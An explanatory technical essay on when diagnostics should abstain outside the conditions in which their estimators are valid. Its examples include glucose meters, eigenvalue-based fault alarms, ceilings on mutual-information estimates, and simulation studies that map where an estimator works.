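# When a diagnostic should decline to report: abstention outside the conditions in which its estimator is valid

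## What does it mean for a diagnostic to be valid only under some conditions?

A diagnostic turns data into a number and the number into a verdict, such as "alarm" or "no alarm". Blood tests, fault detectors and statistical tests are examples. The number comes from an estimator, a procedure that approximates an unknown quantity from data. Every estimator has a validated range, which is the set of combinations of dimension, sample size and data distribution in which someone has shown that it meets a stated accuracy criterion. Outside that range, most estimators still return a number that looks normal but may be far from the true value. A diagnostic can guard against this with a gate, a check that the data must pass before anyone reports or interprets the estimate. If the data fail the check, the diagnostic abstains, meaning it gives no verdict.

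### A glucose meter, from blood to verdict

A home blood glucose meter, for example, estimates the glucose concentration in a drop of blood from a chemical reaction on a test strip, and displays the estimate in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these meters, and its nonbinding guidance, *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020), describes the studies that manufacturers should submit. At least 350 lay users should test themselves, with 95% of the readings within 15% of a laboratory measurement and 99% within 20%.

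The measuring range follows from that criterion. FDA expects a meter to work at least from 50 to 400 mg/dL, unless the manufacturer can justify a different range on clinical grounds. If a meter is too inaccurate at the low end, the manufacturer should raise the lower limit to the point where the meter meets the criterion. Below that limit, the meter should show a code such as "LOW" instead of a number. Clinical laboratories have a similar concept called the reportable range.

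A glucose meter's validity depends on hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, as well as on the glucose level. *Performance of New Roche Cobas Pulse Glucose Meter Against Potential Interfering Substances* reports that two meters read too high when hematocrit was low and too low when it was high, though the errors mostly stayed within accepted limits for hematocrit between 20% and 60%. FDA recommends that home meters claim this same hematocrit range, and notes that lay users generally cannot determine their own hematocrit. A user can therefore be outside the validated range without any indication on the display.

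An estimate θ̂ of a true value θ would typically vary if the whole measurement were repeated many times under the same conditions. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a guide to testing estimators on artificial data, defines bias as the average error over such repetitions, E[θ̂] − θ. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, and its square root is the standard error. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. Interval coverage is the probability that a stated uncertainty interval contains θ, so a sound 95% interval should contain it in 95% of repetitions. All of these are averages over some way of generating the data, so a statement of bias is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions. For a meter that tests blood, those conditions include whose blood is tested and at what concentrations.

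A diagnostic signal is an estimate that people compare with a threshold and read as evidence that something is or is not wrong. For example, a meter might sound an alarm whenever it reads below 70 mg/dL. Its false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its power is the probability of an alarm when something is wrong. Medicine has its own names for nearly the same quantities. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive result in a person who has the condition, and specificity as the probability of a negative result in a person who does not.

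Suppose the meter is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 5 mg/dL. A person whose true level is 80 then sets off a false alarm 2.3% of the time, and a person at 60 sets off a correct one 97.7% of the time. If the blood differs from the blood the manufacturer used to validate the meter, and every reading is therefore 8 mg/dL too high, the alarm goes off for the person at 60 only about 66% of the time. If every reading is instead 8 mg/dL too low, the false alarm rate for the person at 80 rises to about 34%. The threshold and the error rates in the manual are unchanged in both cases. The error arises in the step from data to estimate, and it affects the verdict because the biased estimate is what gets compared with the threshold.

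### How conditions move

Conditions can leave the validated range when the dimension, sample size or distribution changes. Dimension is the number of quantities that the estimator handles together. The meter handles one, while a basic metabolic panel, a common set of blood tests, has eight. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a guide to machine learning in the clinical laboratory, describes the simplest gate as a permitted range for each variable, but adds that methods that consider all the variables jointly are more common because they can account for interactions. These joint methods must estimate how the variables move together. Eight variables have 28 pairwise correlations and a hundred have 4,950, so a method's success with eight variables is weak evidence that it will work with a hundred.

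Sample size is the number of observations used to compute the estimate. With fewer observations, the estimate's variance grows, and the approximations many methods use to derive intervals and thresholds may no longer hold. This is loosely comparable to the size of the blood drop for the meter. Too little blood can produce an inaccurate reading, and FDA recommends that the meter detect this and give no result.

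Distribution shifts are harder to see because the data arrive in the usual format and quantity. A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which someone validated a method and the data to which it is now applied. The joint distribution of the inputs x and the answer y factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three types of shift by holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

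| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, p(x) | The relation of answer to input, p(y given x) | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | How often each class occurs, p(y) | What each class looks like, p(x given y) | A test developed in a specialist clinic screens the general population |
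| Concept shift | The relation of answer to input, p(y given x) | How often each input occurs, p(x) | Doctors revise the definition of a disease |

The night-time camera example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Usage varies slightly, and the same paper also illustrates label shift with the appearance of a new class.

Covariate shift does damage because the estimator learned the true relation only where it had data. Label shift can leave a test's sensitivity and specificity unchanged and still change the share of its alarms that are correct. If both are 90%, then 90% of alarms are correct in a clinic where half the patients are ill, but only about 8% are correct in a population where 1% are ill. Concept shift is the hardest to detect from the inputs alone, because in its pure form the inputs do not change.

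How a change is classified depends partly on which variables are recorded. If hematocrit is among the inputs, a ward full of anemic patients is a covariate shift. If hematocrit isn't measured, the same strip signal now corresponds to a lower glucose level than before, so the relation between input and answer has changed.

### Why an uncertainty interval does not settle the matter

An interval around each estimate makes a gate unnecessary only if the interval widens in response to whatever has made the estimate poor. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a textbook chapter on predictive modeling, gives an example in which it does not. A linear regression forecasts how many people enter a Chicago train station each day, using data that end in August 2016. Its root mean squared error was 0.865 over the last two weeks of those data (August 15 to 28), which the model had not seen, and 17.2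 over two weeks in June 2020, during the pandemic. For June 1, 2020, the recorded figure was 0.002, but the model forecast 20.1, with a 95% interval from 15.9 to 24.3, which was about as wide as the intervals for 2016.

The half-width of a prediction interval in linear regression is t · s · √(1 + h), where t is a constant for the chosen confidence level, s measures the scatter of the training data around the fitted line, and h grows as the new inputs move away from the center of the training inputs. Here s comes from data collected before the pandemic, and the formula has no term for a change in the relation between past and present ridership. Only h depends on the new inputs, and it did not grow enough to give a warning. A separate check that measured how far the inputs lay from the training data did better, placing the first five days of June 2020 farther out than about 99.7% of that data.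 It worked because the inputs included ridership on earlier dates. In the first days of the collapse, when those earlier dates still preceded the drop, the inputs would still have looked normal.

More data can make a biased estimator's confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value, because the intervals narrow and, as *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* puts it, "zero-in on the wrong value". If the estimator has a constant bias b and a standard error of σ/√n, its nominal 95% interval has a true coverage of Φ(1.96 − b√n/σ) − Φ(−1.96 − b√n/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For a bias of one fifth of σ, coverage is 83% with 25 observations, 48% with 100 and 2% with 400.

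Glucose meters show the same thing outside the textbook. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Evaluation of Three Portable Blood Glucose Meters for Human Use*, tried three human meters on blood from 69 dogs. Repeated readings of one sample agreed well, with an average scatter of 2.4% to 6.1% of the mean depending on the meter, and no dog's hematocrit fell outside the range that the study gives for the devices. Yet only 28%, 48% and 58% of the readings met the limits of the international standard, which requires 95%. Those limits are 15 mg/dL either way at low concentrations and 15% at higher ones. For the two steadier meters, a scatter of 2% or 3% cannot produce so many misses of that size. Most of the error must be common to all readings of a sample, and an interval built from repeat readings would be narrow and in the wrong place. (The blood came from the jugular vein and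 not from a fingertip, so species was not the only thing that differed.)

A range check that relies on the estimate can fail along with it. Many hormone tests use two antibodies that bind to different sides of the hormone, forming a "sandwich" that produces the signal. *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results* explains that at extremely high concentrations, the hormone saturates both antibodies separately, so few sandwiches form and the test gives a falsely low result, which is called the high-dose hook effect. For the hormone prolactin, according to *Controversial issues in the management of hyperprolactinemia and prolactinomas*, the false result is usually within the normal reference range or slightly above it. *Comparison of a point-of-care serum amyloid A analyzer* reports on a device for horse blood that should display ">3,000 mg/L" above its limit, but did so in only 2 of the 12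 measurements where the expected concentration was that high. Diluting the sample exposes the error, because the diluted blood gives a higher reading than the original.

### Two reasons to abstain, and three outcomes

A diagnostic may abstain because the evidence, read by a valid estimator, lies close to the decision boundary (ambiguity abstention). *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* simulates a case with two classes and 50 test points, in which the model abstains whenever the predicted probability is within 0.15 of one half. It abstains on nine points, six of which it would have classified correctly. Its accuracy is 80% on the remaining 41 points, compared with 78% on all 50. More evidence of the same kind can help in ambiguous cases, because a second measurement may move the estimate away from the boundary.

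Out-of-range abstention is different because it happens when nobody has validated the estimator for the current conditions. The estimate may be far from the decision boundary, and repeating the measurement may repeat the error. The remedy is to use another method or bring the case back into range, for example by diluting the sample.

Machine learning research makes a similar distinction but groups the cases slightly differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which applies when a case is too unlike the training examples. Its ambiguity rejection also covers regions where the model has the wrong form, such as a straight boundary fitted to a curved one. This is a failure of the estimator, so it belongs under out-of-range abstention as defined above. Novelty rejection concerns a single new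 case, so it doesn't cover an estimate that rests on too few observations.

The order of the checks matters. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a design in which a separate filter checks the input x first and passes it to the predictor only if it is acceptable. An ambiguity check uses the predictor's own output. For example, Chow's 1970 rule, the classic rule for rejecting doubtful cases, uses the class probabilities. If someone had set an alarm for ridership below 10, the Chicago forecast of 20.1 and its entire interval would have been above the threshold, so the alarm would not have gone off on a day when the station was almost empty.

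A diagnostic that can abstain has three possible outcomes: signal, no signal, and not assessable. "No signal" means that a valid estimator was applied to the data and detected nothing, which is reassuring only to the extent that the test has the power to detect a signal. "Not assessable" offers no reassurance because there is no finding. If a display shows a blank or a green light for both, readers may mistake a missing result for good news. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* therefore recommends that studies list positive, indeterminate and negative results separately in a three-by-two table.

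Both kinds of abstention fall under the third outcome, but the reason should be reported with it. Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish between intermediate results, which are valid and informative but not decisive, uninterpretable results, which are invalid, and missing results, which were never recorded. A glucose meter that displays "LOW" is a further case, because it withholds the figure but still reports that glucose is low. This is reasonable as long as the meter still gets the direction right beyond its limit. In the hook effect, a test gets the direction wrong.

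### Two meanings of "calibration"

Besides adjusting an instrument against a reference, "calibration" can mean two things in the study of abstention. Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. A threshold is calibrated when someone has set it to meet an error target, such as at most 5% of reported verdicts being wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) studies thresholds. Its classifier answers only when the highest class probability is large enough. A stricter threshold rejects more cases, so whoever sets it must weigh the error rate against the share of cases left unanswered. The paper uses conformal prediction to obtain error guarantees. This family of methods sets thresholds from past cases with known answers.

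A model can produce calibrated probabilities without having a decision threshold that meets its error target, and vice versa. A perfectly calibrated probability of 51% is accurate but supports no verdict, while a threshold can meet its error target on scores that are not probabilities. Each property is guaranteed only under the conditions in which it was established. Conformal guarantees are "distribution-free" because they assume no particular shape for the data, but they require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the joint distribution does not depend on the order of the cases. A threshold calibrated on daytime images therefore has no guaranteed error rate on images taken at night.

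## How do high dimension and small samples make a diagnostic mislead?

Suppose engineers attach d vibration sensors to a machine. While the machine is healthy, each sensor's readings vary around zero with variance 1, independently of the other sensors. A fault such as a loose mount makes many sensors move together. To detect such faults, the engineers collect n rounds of readings and compute the sample covariance matrix, a d × d table with each sensor's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. They then take the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the largest sample variance of any weighted combination of the sensors whose squared weights sum to 1. In a healthy machine, every such combination has a true variance of 1, so the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is also 1. The engineers want to detect any combination with 50% more variance than it should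 have, so they set the alarm to go off when the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.5.

### Noise alone can set off the alarm

With 10 sensors and 1,000 rounds, the alarm does not go off on healthy machines. With 100 sensors and 100 rounds, it goes off on almost every healthy machine, because the largest eigenvalue is then close to 4.

The largest eigenvalue is too high because it is the variance of whichever combination of sensors happens to vary most in this sample, and 100 sensors can be combined in a huge number of ways. For one combination chosen in advance, the sample variance is correct on average, and with 100 rounds it would exceed 1.5 about once in 1,000 tries. The eigenvalues still average about 1, but they spread out above and below it.

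The spread of the sample eigenvalues depends on the ratio c = d/n. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) gives the limits for pure noise of unit variance. As d and n grow with c fixed, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)², and the largest converges to the upper end, called the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

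| Sensors (d) | Rounds (n) | d/n | Limit of the largest eigenvalue for pure noise | Alarm set at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.21 | Quiet |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.50 | Borderline |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.73 | Goes off |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 4.00 | Goes off |

The alarm therefore needs more than about 20 rounds per sensor. If an engineer adds sensors to a working system without collecting more rounds, the alarm can become unreliable even though the machine and the threshold haven't changed.

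Other fixed cutoffs have the same weakness. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) lists several rules for deciding which eigenvalues are "large", including Kaiser's, which keeps every eigenvalue above the average. On pure noise with d = n = 100, about 39 of the 100 eigenvalues pass Kaiser's rule, although the true variance is the same in every direction.

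Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms. For pure noise, the largest eigenvalue's distance from the edge, divided by n^(−2/3) · c^(−1/6) · (1 + √c)^(4/3), follows the tabulated Tracy–Widom distribution. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) describes tests that take their thresholds from this distribution. For d = n = 100, a threshold of about 4.1 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If the engineers don't trust the formula, they can shuffle each sensor's readings separately and see how large the top eigenvalue becomes. Shuffling keeps each sensor's variance but destroys any relation between sensors. Binnie and colleagues also describe this permutation test.

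### A fault that the new threshold misses

The reset alarm is useful only if a fault pushes the largest eigenvalue above 4.1. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the standard model for this question, the spike model. In the model, each round of readings is ordinary noise plus a signal of random size along a fixed line. The variance along that line is 1 + h, where h is the excess caused by the fault, and the variance in every perpendicular direction is 1.

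The largest sample eigenvalue responds to h only above a critical value. In the limit, according to Baik and Silverstein,

- if h ≤ √c, the largest eigenvalue converges to (1 + √c)², the same value as for pure noise;
- if h > √c, it separates from the rest and converges to (1 + h)(1 + c/h).

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, first described in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, which treats complex-valued data. With d = n = 100, the critical excess is 1, so a fault that raises the variance in one direction to 1.5 or 1.8 leaves the limit at 4.00. A variance of 3 raises the limit to 4.50, and a variance of 4 raises it to 5.33.

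These limits are fairly accurate at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated data with d/n = 0.5 and two directions of true variance 3 and 4, for which the theory predicts eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. One sample with d = 100 gave 3.55 and 4.66, and one with d = 1,000 gave 3.78 and 4.59. Replacing the normal noise with random values of +1 and −1 gave similar results. The theorem also covers non-normal data, provided the fourth moment is finite, which excludes distributions with very heavy tails.

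Above the transition the eigenvalue is too high, but by a known amount, so the engineers can correct it. If λ is the observed eigenvalue, solving λ = (1 + h)(1 + c/h) for h gives

h = ½ · [(λ − 1 − c) + √((λ − 1 − c)² − 4c)].

For λ = 5.33 and c = 1, this correctly returns h = 3. If λ lies inside the range of the noise eigenvalues, the expression under the square root is negative and the formula has no real solution. This is a natural place for a gate, because every excess from 0 up to √c is then compatible with what the engineers saw. The correction also becomes less reliable before it fails, because it multiplies a small error in λ by 1/(1 − c/h²) to give the error in h. With c = 1, this factor is 1.1 at h = 3 and 3.3 at h = 1.2.

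Onatski and colleagues prove that, below the transition, the probability that an alarm based on the largest eigenvalue detects a fault equals its false alarm rate in the limit. A 5% test goes off 5% of the time whether or not the fault is present. When it doesn't go off, the odds that a weak fault is present are the same as before the test.

### What the rest of the spectrum can add

A weak fault leaves slight traces in the eigenvalues below the largest. The simplest is in the sum of all d eigenvalues, which equals the total variance of the sensors. For d = n = 100, the expected total is 100 in a healthy machine and 100.8 with a fault of h = 0.8. The total has a standard error of about 1.4, so a 5% test would detect the fault about 14% of the time. However, the test works only if the engineers know the noise variance very accurately. If the true noise variance is 1.01 instead of 1, the expected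 total rises by 1, more than the 0.8 that the fault adds.

Onatski and colleagues derive the highest power that any test based on the eigenvalues can reach below the transition. They also derive the power of specific tests, including one by Ledoit and Wolf that measures how far the eigenvalues scatter around 1. At a 5% false alarm rate, their formulas give the following detection rates.

| Excess variance h, as a share of the critical value √c | Largest eigenvalue | Ledoit–Wolf test | Best possible, noise variance unknown | Best possible, noise variance known |
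|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 29% |
| 99% | 5% | 12% | 33% | 40% |

Earlier authors had called the transition a fundamental limit of detection. Onatski and colleagues reply that this is "overly pessimistic", because the power of the best test approaches 100% as h approaches the critical value. It does, but so slowly that even at 99% of the critical value, the best test misses the fault more often than it finds it. For the engineers, a test on the whole spectrum is a modest improvement, but the absence of an alarm is still not good evidence of health.

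Tests that use the data in other ways cannot do much better if the fault could lie in any direction. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) shows that when all directions are equally likely, no test below the transition can bring both error rates to zero as the data grow, whether or not it uses the eigenvalues. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), no method can estimate the direction better than a random guess in that case either.

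Knowing something about the fault can lower the limit. If a loose mount affects only a few sensors, a test can search only combinations of a few sensors, which is a much smaller set. Perry and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue is sometimes not the best statistic for such sparse signals, but in several of the settings they study, the only known tests that perform better take too long to compute.

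### When d/n is the wrong ratio to watch

A small d/n is not always enough to make the diagnostic safe. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, confirm that the transition disappears in the classical model when d/n tends to zero, since every signal then separates from the noise. But they also study data with a second, unwanted signal in a random direction, such as a measurement problem that affects a whole batch. The chance overlap between the two directions moves the true eigenvalue by an amount of order 1/d, while sampling error is of order 1/√n, so their relative size depends on d²/n.

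With 10 sensors and 100,000 rounds, 1/√n is about 0.003 and 1/d is 0.1. More rounds don't reduce the 1/d error, because the unwanted direction is drawn once and shared by every round. An interval for the original signal's strength would be far too narrow if it allowed only for sampling error.

### Mutual information has a ceiling

Some estimates stop rising once the true value passes a certain point. This happens with estimates of mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Mutual information is the average of log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x,y) is the joint probability density and p(x) and p(y) are the densities of x and y alone. It is zero only if the variables are independent. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

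Older methods estimate the densities directly, and they need very large samples in high dimension. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that a sample must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where A is the range of each variable, a is the size of the density's smallest features, and K is the total number of dimensions. For A/a = 10 and K = 10, that means far more than ten billion observations.

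Newer methods avoid the densities by training a neural network to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on what such bounds can guarantee. Suppose a procedure turns N observations into a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution of the data. Then, for every distribution and N of at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. This limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 observations and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would require about 90 trillion observations.

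Their proof is easiest to follow for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much a distribution p differs from a distribution q, of which mutual information is a special case:

1. Mix a little of p into q, so that each observation comes from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Call the mixture q′.
2. The density of q′ is everywhere at least 1/N times that of p, so the divergence of p from q′ is at most ln N.
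3. A sample of N observations from q′ has at least a one in four chance of containing nothing from p. In that case it looks exactly like a sample from q.
4. A procedure that is valid for every distribution must usually report at most ln N on samples from q′. It cannot distinguish many of those samples from samples of q, so it must usually report at most ln N for q too, even if the true divergence is enormous.

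For mutual information itself, McAllester and Stratos use a similar argument about entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a single variable. They replace the rare outcomes of a distribution with about N² outcomes, few enough to keep the entropy low but so many that a sample of N is unlikely to contain any of them twice. The replacement therefore can't be detected from the sample. The factor of 2 in the limit comes from the square in N².

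The theorem applies only to lower bounds that hold with high confidence for all distributions. Someone who assumes that the data are jointly normal can calculate mutual information from correlations, and this formula can give arbitrarily large values, but the answer depends on the assumption. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the correlation formula matched the true value on normal data but failed once they cubed one of the variables, which does not change the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropy estimates. Their estimator can report large values, but they say it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

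Published guarantees can also be wrong. The paper that introduced MINE, a popular neural estimator, included a theorem that a moderate number of observations was enough for an accurate result. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of such a variable without allowing for its much larger range. The average of an exponential can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample.

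### InfoNCE and classifier-based estimates

A widely used neural estimator called InfoNCE has a lower ceiling, which comes from its formula. It takes a batch of B matched pairs (x, y) and trains a network to give each x a higher score with its own y than with the other y's in the batch. The estimate is the average of the logarithm of

(score of the true pair) / (average score of x with all B candidates).

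The scores are positive, and the true pair is one of the B candidates. The average in the denominator is therefore at least 1/B times the numerator, so the ratio cannot exceed B and the estimate cannot exceed log B. Abdelaleem and colleagues used batches of 128, for which the limit is 7 bits. As they raised the true value, the estimate leveled off at about 7 bits, even though they supplied new data at every training step so that the network never ran short of examples. SMILE, an alternative that restricts the network's scores to a fixed range, gave estimates above 7 bits but began to overestimate the true value.

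InfoNCE with batches of 128 can't give an estimate above 7 bits. An alarm for a system whose output reveals more than 10 bits about a secret would therefore never go off, while an alarm for a sensor whose output contains less than 10 bits about the thing it measures would go off every time. Raising the ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch, so a ceiling of 20 bits takes a batch of about a million.

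Brain-imaging researchers face a similar ceiling when they use a classifier to guess which of k pictures a person was looking at. Fano's inequality converts the classifier's error rate into a lower bound on the mutual information between picture and brain response. Zheng and Benjamini (2016) explain in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* that this bound can never exceed log k, which is 1 bit for two pictures.

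Zheng and Benjamini remove the ceiling by assuming that the data are high-dimensional and that many nearly independent components each contribute a little. Under these assumptions, the error rate of the best possible classifier for two pictures is Φ(−√I), where I is the mutual information in nats and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate then depends on small error rates, which are difficult to measure. Ten errors in 1,000 trials give an estimate of 7.8 bits, while one error gives 13.8 bits. With no errors, the formula returns infinity unless the researcher adjusts the error rate. Zheng and Benjamini acknowledge that the number of trials needed grows at least exponentially with the mutual information.

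Abdelaleem and colleagues write that no accepted tests show when neural estimates of mutual information have failed, and they propose checking an estimate by repeating it on subsamples of the data.

### Correlation dimension has one too

Correlation dimension estimates how many dimensions a cloud of points really occupies. Binnie and colleagues define it using C(r), the probability that two randomly chosen points are less than a distance r apart. If C(r) shrinks like r^d as r gets small, the correlation dimension is d. Researchers who study dynamical systems estimate d from the slope of log C(r) against log r. Some take a low value as evidence that a few hidden variables drive a complicated signal.

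The Eckmann–Ruelle bound limits the slope that N points can show. N points form about N²/2 pairs. If the power law holds all the way up to the diameter D of the cloud, the share of pairs closer than r is (r/D)^d. To measure anything at distance r, a researcher needs at least one pair that close, which requires ½N²(r/D)^d ≥ 1. Dropping the factor of ½ gives

d ≤ 2 log N / log(D/r).

If the smallest usable r is a tenth of the diameter, the limit is 2 log₁₀ N. For 1,000 points the limit is 6, and measuring a dimension of 10 would take 100,000 points. A 20-dimensional cloud of 1,000 points can therefore give an estimate of about 6 or less, with no sign in the plot that the estimate is wrong.

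The figure of 6 is rough because the derivation assumes that, whatever the cloud's shape, a fraction 0.1^d of the pairs are separated by less than a tenth of its diameter. For points spread evenly through a solid ball, that distance should be compared with the radius instead, so the fraction is closer to 0.2^d. In six dimensions, 1,000 such points have about 26 pairs within a tenth of the diameter, compared with half a pair under the original assumption. The expected number falls to one at about eight dimensions. Withholding every estimate above 2 log₁₀ N would therefore sometimes be too strict. Still, one pair is far too few to fit a slope, so an estimate just under the limit isn't trustworthy.

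A better volume formula changes the constant but leaves the logarithm, which also appears in limits that don't involve correlation dimension. Binnie and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which any N points fit into about 8 ln N / ε² dimensions if their distances may change by a fraction ε. The number of points needed to reveal a high dimension this way again grows exponentially with the dimension. They also point out that a one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends enough. Every estimate of dimension therefore relies on an assumption about how sharply the underlying shape can bend, which the points alone cannot confirm.

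### What recalibration can repair

Recalibrating a diagnostic means changing its threshold or applying a correction formula to its estimate. Either way, the verdict is still a function of the same number. If that number has the same distribution with and without a fault, so does every function of it, and no threshold or formula can distinguish the two situations.

By this criterion, the false alarms at 1.5 can be repaired. So can the upward bias above the transition, because the eigenvalue there still rises with the true variance. The failure to detect a weak fault below the transition can't be repaired with this statistic. Neither can a saturated InfoNCE estimate, because true values of 12 and 20 bits both give estimates of about 7 bits. Adding a constant to correct for the average shortfall would raise the ceiling, but both values would still get the same estimate.

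For these failures, the engineers have to change the data, the statistic or the assumptions. More data help once h exceeds √(d/n), that is, once n exceeds d/h². To detect 50% excess variance with 100 sensors, they need more than 400 rounds. With 2,000 rounds, the noise edge is 1.50 and the faulty direction gives about 1.65, so an alarm set slightly above 1.5 would work as intended. An added assumption, such as that the fault affects only a few sensors, can reduce the number of rounds needed, but then the gate should check that assumption too. If none of these changes is possible, the remaining option is out-of-range abstention.

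Recalibration can also hide a loss of power. With 100 sensors, 100 rounds and a threshold of 1.5, the alarm goes off on every machine, and the engineers soon notice. After they raise the threshold to 4.1, it goes off on 5% of healthy machines, as specified, so a trial on healthy machines would find nothing wrong. But in the limit it also goes off on only 5% of machines with 50% excess variance, the fault they built it to find. If the alarm stays off, the result for that fault should be "not assessable". For a fault that raises the variance to 4, the normal approximation that Sakuma and Valeau cite gives a detection rate of about 99%, so the result should be "no signal". The engineers therefore need to state the size of fault along with the result.

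## How can the conditions under which an estimator works be mapped in advance?

For the vibration sensors, a formula gives the number of rounds at which the alarm starts to work. Most estimators have no such formula, or have one that holds only for very large samples. Their users can still find the validated range by experiment. They create artificial data with a known answer, apply the estimator, and count how often the estimate is close enough. Repeating this under many conditions maps where the estimator works.

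### Building a map by simulation

Suppose the engineers want to report the excess variance h that a fault causes, with a 95% interval. They could take four steps to map the conditions under which their method works.

1. Choose the axes, meaning the conditions that may affect accuracy. The engineers pick the number of rounds n, the number of sensors d, the noise level, and the tail weight, which is how often extreme readings occur. Five values of n, four of d, three noise levels and three tail weights give 180 combinations, or cells.
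2. Generate data with a known truth. For each cell, a computer draws many artificial datasets in which h has a value that the engineers set.
3. Fix the pass criterion before running anything. Here, a cell passes if at least 94% of the intervals contain the true h. Engineers who chose the criterion afterwards could adjust it to admit the cells they hoped to use.
4. Run the simulation and mark each cell as passed, failed or untested. A gate should treat an untested cell like a failed one.

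An estimator sometimes returns nothing, for example because its algorithm does not converge. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends counting these cases first, since they rarely occur at random. If a method crashes on the hardest datasets, its coverage on the remaining datasets makes it look better than it is.

Tail weight needs its own axis because more data may not fix the problem it causes. The textbook interval for the variance of a single sensor's readings assumes that they are normally distributed. In large samples of normal data, it contains the true variance 95% of the time. For Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal but produces more extreme values, coverage approaches 89% as the sample grows. With 5 degrees of freedom, it approaches 67%. Extreme values make the sample variance vary more than the formula accounts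 for, and a larger sample does not correct this error.

An axis is useful in a gate only if the user can tell where the new data lie on it. The person who runs the simulation knows the tail weight, but the engineers have to estimate it from their readings, which is hard because 100 rounds contain few extreme values. If they can't narrow it down, they should use the method only where it passes at every plausible tail weight.

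The artificial data must also resemble the data on which the estimator will be used. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviews 100 articles from one volume of a statistics journal. In 97 of them, the researchers generated data from a mathematical model, and in 69 of those they set the model's parameters without reference to any real data. The most careful study took its settings from 14,886 published meta-analyses. Researchers can also resample an existing dataset, which preserves its irregularities but usually covers only one set of conditions.

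### What a map costs

The share of intervals that contain the truth is itself an estimate. If the true coverage is C and the simulation has N runs, its standard error is √(C(1 − C)/N). At 95% coverage, a standard error of half a percentage point takes

N = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 runs per cell.

With 1,900 runs per cell, a cell with true coverage of 95% fails the engineers' criterion about 2% of the time, so about four of the 180 cells would fail by chance even if all had true coverage of 95%. A cell with true coverage of 93% passes about 4% of the time. The whole map takes 342,000 runs, or four days on one processor at one second per run. Adding a fifth axis with four values would increase that to 16 days.

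Published simulations are often smaller. The most common sizes in the review were 500 and 1,000 runs, which give standard errors of 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points. Only four of the 87 articles that stated the number of runs gave a reason for it, and 93 of the 100 articles reviewed did not mention simulation error.

### Between the tested cells and beyond them

Engineers will often have data that fall between two tested cells, such as 150 rounds when they tested 100 and 200. If both neighbors passed and accuracy changes steadily along the axis, it is usually reasonable to assume that the cell between them would pass too. However, accuracy doesn't always change steadily.

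An estimator can work at two tested conditions and fail between them, as least-squares regression shows. Take 100 observations and d independent, normally distributed predictors, and let the predictors account for four times as much variance as the noise. When d exceeds 100, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and a common convention is to use the set with the smallest sum of squares. In units of the noise variance, errors in the coefficients add an average of 1.0 to the squared error of a new prediction with 50 predictors, and 3.0 with 200. Ignoring the predictors and always guessing the average would add 4, so the regression beats guessing at both points. But with 98 predictors, the added error is 98. The error rises sharply when the number of predictors is close to the number of observations, and a map with cells only at 50 and 200 predictors would miss this.

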